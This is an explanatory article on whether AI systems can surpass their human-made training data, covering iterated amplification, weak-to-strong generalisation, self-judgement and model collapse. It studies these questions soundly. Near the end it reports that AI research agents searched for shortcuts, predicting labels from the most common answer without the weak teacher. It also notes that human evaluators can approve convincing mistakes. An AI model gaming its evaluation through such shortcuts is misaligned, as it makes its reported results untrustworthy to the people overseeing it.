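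Sometimes a model has only found an existing answer. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), an OpenAI executive claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had located solutions already in the literature. By contrast, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came while human mathematicians were closing in on an answer. Two of those mathematicians alleged that OpenAI had used their ideas, which it denied, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

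A solution that owes nothing to recent work may still build on centuries of earlier mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used AI to obtain a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Other mathematicians were still assessing it at the end of the month. Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report, quotes Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London, who considers the proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it rests on structures that people built.

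### Learning from experience or from people

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, think human data will matter less and less. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that developers have used up most of the high-quality human text that could improve a strong model, and that this text can't contain theorems and technologies people haven't discovered yet. They expect most progress to come from systems that act in the world over long periods and learn from the consequences.

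Silver and Sutton also think human text contains the errors of its time. A system that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one that had learned from people 300 years ago might have explained them by Newton's mechanics. Each advance required experiments whose results could contradict what everyone believed, and a system that only imitates human reasoning doesn't run such experiments. They make a similar argument against rewards that depend on people's opinions, since a system can't learn a strategy if the people judging it don't see its value.

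The best argument for human data is that these systems rarely improve much without it. GPT-2 was too weak to start the STaR loop, and R1-Zero began with a model that could already solve some competition problems. Silver and Sutton's own example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that learned from about 100,000 human-made formal proofs before generating some 100 million more through reinforcement learning. The human proofs made up only 0.1% of the total, but without them the system might have had few successes to learn from.

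AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples, and our ancestors developed language with nobody to copy, so learning doesn't always have to start with imitation. But evolution had an enormous amount of time, and Go has a small board and fixed rules. In open-ended tasks, random behaviour succeeds so rarely that starting from nothing would probably waste most of the available computation. A system could start with problems that random attempts can solve and then move to harder ones, as GPT-J moved from short sums to long ones, but someone has to supply a sequence of problems that builds useful skills.

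People also decide which problems are worth solving. Adamczewski and Bloom note that Erdős was as celebrated for his questions as for his theorems, and that their benchmark measures only the ability to answer questions. This human contribution may be shrinking too. Infobae reports that some of the questions in OpenAI's October release were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that several mathematicians suspected the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked about this.

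Outside games, mathematics and programming, experience takes longer to collect. Silver and Sutton suggest that a system helping someone learn Spanish could use the person's exam results as its reward. If the exam takes place after six months, 64 attempts would take half a year with 64 learners, or 32 years if made one after another. A system that starts with what teachers already know will need far fewer attempts.

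## Improving on human data when only people or models can judge

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses a city's choice between two public transit designs as an example of a task too large for one person to do or judge well. No program can check the answer. A system could imitate planners' judgements, but those may be far from the best possible. It could instead learn to predict long-term results, but each new result may take a decade to collect.

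### Imitating a person who has assistants

Christiano's bootstrapping proposal, which he and his colleagues call iterated amplification, is to give the person help from the system itself. Write $H$ for the person and $X_n$ for the system after $n$ rounds of training. The next version learns to imitate the person working with several copies of the current one:

$$X_{n+1}\approx\mathrm{Amplify}^{H}(X_n)$$

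The person splits a question into smaller ones, the copies answer those, and the person combines the answers. The system then trains only on the original question and the final answer, so it has to learn to do in one step what took the person several. Two rounds on the transit designs might go like this:

1. At first the system's answers are useless, so the person works alone on small questions, such as how long passengers on one bus route would wait under each design. The system learns to copy these answers.
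2. The person moves on to which design serves the eastern suburbs better. She asks copies of the system about waiting times, fares and delays on each route there, then weighs the answers. The system learns to answer the larger question directly.

In a third round, she could ask about each district and compare the two designs as a whole. If every question splits into five, a perfect imitator would reproduce the work of one person after the first round, six people after the second, 31 after the third and about 2.4 million after the tenth.

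The ceiling argument still applies within each round, because we can't expect the system to beat the person and her assistants. But each round gives it a better source to imitate. AlphaGo Zero improved in a similar way by imitating its own search, but it could use the rules of Go to determine who had won. Here, the only indication of what makes a transit design good is how the person weighs the answers.

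Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks, with a short program in place of the person. In one task, the system had to find where an item ends up when the same shuffle of 64 positions is repeated up to 63 times. The program could split this problem in half. For 12 shuffles, the first subquestion was where the item would be after six, and the second was where an item starting from that position would be after six more.

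The system learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a system trained on the correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. The program had to demonstrate how to split and combine questions only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, while ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers.

### Where the cycle could fail

The proposal assumes that hard tasks divide into parts that people can do. The experiments don't test this, because the researchers chose tasks they already knew how to divide. A planner may sense that a design is wrong without knowing which questions would reveal the problem, much as surgeons describing an operation leave out steps they perform automatically. Byrnes's argument about linear algebra suggests a harder case, in which nobody can answer the small questions without first spending weeks learning the concepts.

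Christiano and colleagues reply that dividing a task only has to help a little. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one, the next system has something better to learn from. The copies can also work one after another, and they don't have the conflicting interests that make human organisations hard to manage. This reply is more convincing for transit planning, which organisations already divide into parts, than for inventing a new branch of mathematics.

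The proposal also works only if errors do not build up. Suppose each answer depends on two answers from the level below, and the system copies an answer correctly 99% of the time. After five levels, an answer depends on 63 correct copies, so it is right only 53% of the time. With 99.9% accuracy per copy, it is right 94% of the time.

In the shuffling task, accuracy fell slightly from one level to the next, but not enough to stop the system from learning. The program returned a question mark when the smaller answers were inconsistent, so it avoided passing on some errors as answers. A person could also flag inconsistent answers, but her assistants are copies of one system and may all make the same mistake, and then their answers would agree.

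Finally, the person has to keep contributing something. Christiano admits in Arbital's *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning* that in some domains his proposal would amount to ordinary reinforcement learning with "a gratuitous human in the loop". In chess, for example, a program can combine evaluations of moves without help, whereas in transit planning the person contributes value judgements, such as how much disruption is acceptable during construction.

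Even that contribution may shrink. To save the person's time, the 2018 method trains a second model to predict how she splits questions and combines answers, and this model generates the training data. She still has to provide new examples as the system's answers change, but if those answers become too complicated for her to assess, she may approve convincing mistakes, as evaluators of ordinary models already do.

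### A strong model with a weak teacher

If people's judgements are flawed, a capable model might still learn from them what people want and then do it better than they could. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small model in place of the person:

1. They trained a small model on a task with correct labels, then had it label new examples. Its labels contained many errors.
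2. They trained a much larger model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do.

They called it weak-to-strong generalisation when the larger model, the student, outperformed the smaller one that had taught it. To measure this, they used the share of the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak teacher}}$$

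The ceiling is the score of the large model trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60, the student scores 70 and the ceiling is 80, the PGR is $(70-60)/(80-60)=0.5$. A student that only matched its teacher would have a PGR of 0.

The experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family. Training the largest took about ten million times as much computation as training the smallest. The tasks were chess puzzles, 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, and predicting which chatbot answers people preferred, which is the job of a reward model.

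| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest teacher and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero for the weakest teachers, above 40% for some pairs closer in size | Training a series of models, each slightly larger than its teacher |
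| Predicting people's preferences | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Training on the text of the answers first added about 10 to 20 points |

The chess result is a small test of bootstrapping. Going from a weak teacher to a strong student in one large step recovered little of the performance gap, but three smaller steps through models of intermediate size recovered more. The same approach helped only slightly with language questions and did not help with predicting preferences, so small steps don't reliably prevent errors from passing from teacher to student.

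### Where the student's extra ability comes from

A model trained to copy labels can become more accurate than the labels. For example, a weak teacher might sort film reviews into positive and negative but usually get sarcasm wrong. The student model has already learned from reading reviews to recognize whether a reviewer liked the film, and sorting reviews that way matches most of the teacher's labels. To match all of them, the student would also have to learn the teacher's errors, which would take many more examples. With limited training, it may sort reviews by whether the reviewer liked the film and therefore classify sarcastic ones correctly.

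If this is right, more training on the same teacher's labels should eventually make the student worse. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this when the student was much larger than the teacher: its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the labels. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have improved the PGR by 15 points, though finding that moment required correct labels.

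*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found a similar pattern when larger language models learned from the outputs of smaller ones. The student did better than its teacher only when data was limited, and it fell back to the teacher's level when given enough data. The ceiling argument therefore holds with enough data, and weak-to-strong generalisation depends on the student imitating its teacher imperfectly.

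The student's extra ability seems to come mostly from its earlier training. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested hundreds of versions of the Pythia and OLMo language models saved at different points in that training. Early versions failed to outperform their weak teachers, and the ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly later in training. In the paper's mathematical model, a student that starts from random parameters can't learn a difficult concept even from correct labels, while a student with suitable earlier training improves on its teacher until the teacher's bias stops further progress. Other theoretical work finds that students can beat their teachers without earlier training, but only under particular assumptions.

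*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyses a case in which the teacher has learned an easy, specialised skill and the student already has a harder, more general one. Training on the teacher's labels gives the student the easier skill, but too much of this training can make it lose the harder one.

In Burns and colleagues' experiment, the largest models could often do about as well with five worked examples in a prompt as with full training on correct labels. This suggests that they could already do most of what the language tasks required. So a student model that outperforms its weak teacher may still not outperform the people who wrote the text it learned from.

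### Why a weak model is an imperfect stand-in for a person

Burns and colleagues give two reasons to expect worse results when people supervise a system more capable than they are. The first is that language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so they are good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. The large models in their experiments had no comparable training in predicting small models, and larger students agreed less with their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did. It could be much easier for a system supervised by people to learn to say what a person would say.

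The second is that the students had probably read human-level answers to similar questions during their original training. A system with abilities beyond any person's would have no such examples, so those abilities might be harder to bring out. Burns and colleagues partly addressed this with an image model whose original training used no labels. It still did much better than the older, weaker model that labelled images for it. They also suggested using children of about eight or nine as the weak supervisors, which would at least replace small models' errors with human ones.

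*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* proposes a way to keep a model from just giving the answers people would give. Its example is a set of labelled dog photographs in which every husky stands on snow. A model could learn that white pixels at the bottom mean "husky", and then fail on a husky standing on grass. The proposal is to search for written instructions $z$ that people find plausible and that also explain the labels:

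$$z^*=\arg\max_z\Big[\log P_H(z)+\sum_i\log P_H(y_i\mid x_i,z)\Big]$$

$P_H(z)$ is how plausible people find the instructions, and $P_H(y_i\mid x_i,z)$ is the probability they would assign to the label $y_i$ for photograph $x_i$ if they followed those instructions. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" fits the photographs as well as the rule about white pixels, but people find it far more plausible. People then use the chosen instructions to label new photographs, and the model imitates them. The instructions would let people benefit from more data than they could study themselves. But searching through long texts is hard, and some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. The post calls this a research proposal rather than a working method.

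### Methods found by AI agents

In 2026 Anthropic had AI agents look for better ways to train on weak labels (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods for predicting which chat answers people preferred, and reached a PGR (performance gap recovered) of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and reached 0.97, which cost about $18,000.

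One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, combines the teacher's label with the student's own opinion. Suppose the student thinks answer A is better with 80% probability, but a teacher that is right 60% of the time prefers B. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is better is

$$\frac{0.8\times0.4}{0.8\times0.4+0.2\times0.6}\approx73\%$$

In that case, the training label should still favour A. The agents' method estimates how reliable the teacher is on each example and trains the student on the corrected labels. It then repeats the estimate with the improved student.

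The agents reached a PGR of 0.97, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against the correct labels. This gave them an outcome check for choosing between methods. Someone training a system to judge transit designs would have no such server, so they couldn't tell a method that recovers 97% of the gap from one that recovers none. The agents also looked for shortcuts. In mathematics, for instance, they found that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so they could predict labels without using the weak teacher.

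The methods didn't transfer reliably either. The best one also worked on mathematics and programming, but another worked on mathematics and failed on programming. In a test on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the method that corrects labels with Bayes' rule improved the score by half a point, which could be chance. The researchers think they failed to get clear enough judgments from the model, and that other ways of eliciting them might work better.

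### Models that judge their own answers

A model can also judge its own answers without a teacher. This could work if the model is better at recognising a good answer than at writing one. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this advantage with the generation-verification gap, which is the accuracy of the answers a model accepts minus the accuracy of all its answers.

Suppose a model writes 100 answers and 40 are correct. It then judges its own answers and accepts 30 of the correct ones and 20 of the wrong ones. Of the 50 accepted answers, 60% are correct, compared with 40% of all 100, so the gap is 20 percentage points. Training on the accepted answers could raise the model's accuracy from 40% towards 60%. If it had accepted half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, the gap would be zero and training would not improve its accuracy.

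The researchers measured this gap for several families of base models, using 128 answers per question. The smallest models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers to math problems. With some ways of judging, larger models closed a greater share of the distance to a perfect score. When asked to rate their answers from 1 to 10, all the models gave 10 more often than any other score, but the ratings from medium and large models were still somewhat informative.

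Whether self-judgement helps also depends on the task. On factual questions, even a model with 72 billion parameters gained less than one percentage point. This makes sense, because a model that doesn't know who won an election can't check a name any better than it can produce one. On small sudoku puzzles, which are easier to check than to solve, the same model's accuracy rose from about 9% to 26%. But smaller models gained nothing on the puzzles, so a task that is easy to check in principle may still be too hard for some models to check.

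Repeating the process gave little further improvement. On school mathematics problems, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds for both large and small models. Pass@k rose for small $k$ and fell for large $k$, much as it does in training with verifiable rewards. Song and colleagues suggest that the models misjudged correct answers they rarely gave, and so removed those answers from their own training data.

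### Self-improvement as sharpening

A model that trains on its own judgements receives no new information about the world. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, therefore describe self-improvement as "sharpening", or shifting probability towards answers that the model already rates highly. The model already has the knowledge, but finding the answers that best reflect it takes computation.

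The simplest rating is the probability the model gives to a whole answer. Finding the most probable answer can be difficult because a model writes one word at a time. Suppose it begins with "Buses" 60% of the time and then continues in one of three equally likely ways, so each complete answer has a probability of 20%. The other 40% of the time it begins with "Trams", and nine times out of ten it continues in the same way, so that answer has a probability of 36%. A model that always chooses the most probable next word will start with "Buses" and miss the "Trams" answer, which is the most probable overall.

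One remedy is to draw many answers from a model and keep the most probable. Huang and colleagues tried this with 50 answers per question on seven models and six tasks, and it was often more accurate than always choosing the most probable next word. For some of these models and tasks, they then trained the model on the selected answers, which also improved its performance. After such training, a model can give the better answer without drawing 50.

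As in training with verifiable rewards, at least one of the model's attempts has to be a good answer. In theory, reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can overcome this limit. With or without such exploration, the model's rating must also favour correct answers, because sharpening reinforces common misconceptions, as a low temperature does.

### When self-judgement adds ability

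Self-judgement mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do. The sudoku gains came from puzzles the model already solved some of the time, and selecting those solutions didn't enable it to solve puzzles it had always failed.

A model could gain ability by judging its own work if what it learned from easy problems carried over to hard ones, as happened when GPT-J moved from short sums to longer ones. Song and colleagues considered this possibility when some of their models improved more than the gap predicted, but found that those models had only become better at putting the answer in the required format. GPT-J's training also had an answer key. Without one, a model that judges its own work has to avoid accepting the same kinds of mistakes at each new level.

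New ability is more likely when the judge has information or tools the writer lacked. For a transit report, these could be passenger figures the writer hadn't seen or a simulation of traffic on a new route. In Song and colleagues' tests, a more capable judge also led to larger improvements in the answers. A weaker judge sometimes failed to improve a stronger model's answers at all, because the remaining mistakes were harder to spot.

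### Repeated training on model output

Without a good judge, repeatedly training a model on its own output can make the model worse. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) describes a 2024 finding by Shumailov and colleagues that models trained on earlier models' output gradually lost the rare parts of the original data. This is called model collapse.

Chance alone can cause this. Suppose one planning report in a hundred proposes a ferry. A model that has learned this rate exactly writes 100 new reports, and the next model trains only on those. There is a 37% chance that none of them proposes a ferry. The next model would then have no example of a ferry proposal to copy, and neither would any model trained only on its output.

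Later work found the danger less severe. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse no longer occurred when researchers added model output to the original data instead of replacing that data. In the example, the ferry reports would stay in the collection, though their share might fall. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis in which Schaeffer and colleagues argue that severe collapse depends on strong assumptions and that the effect may be weaker in realistic training.

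Selecting the better outputs can also help if the judge is reliable. But a judge that consistently gives ferry proposals low scores will remove them from the training data faster than chance would, even if the city needs a ferry.
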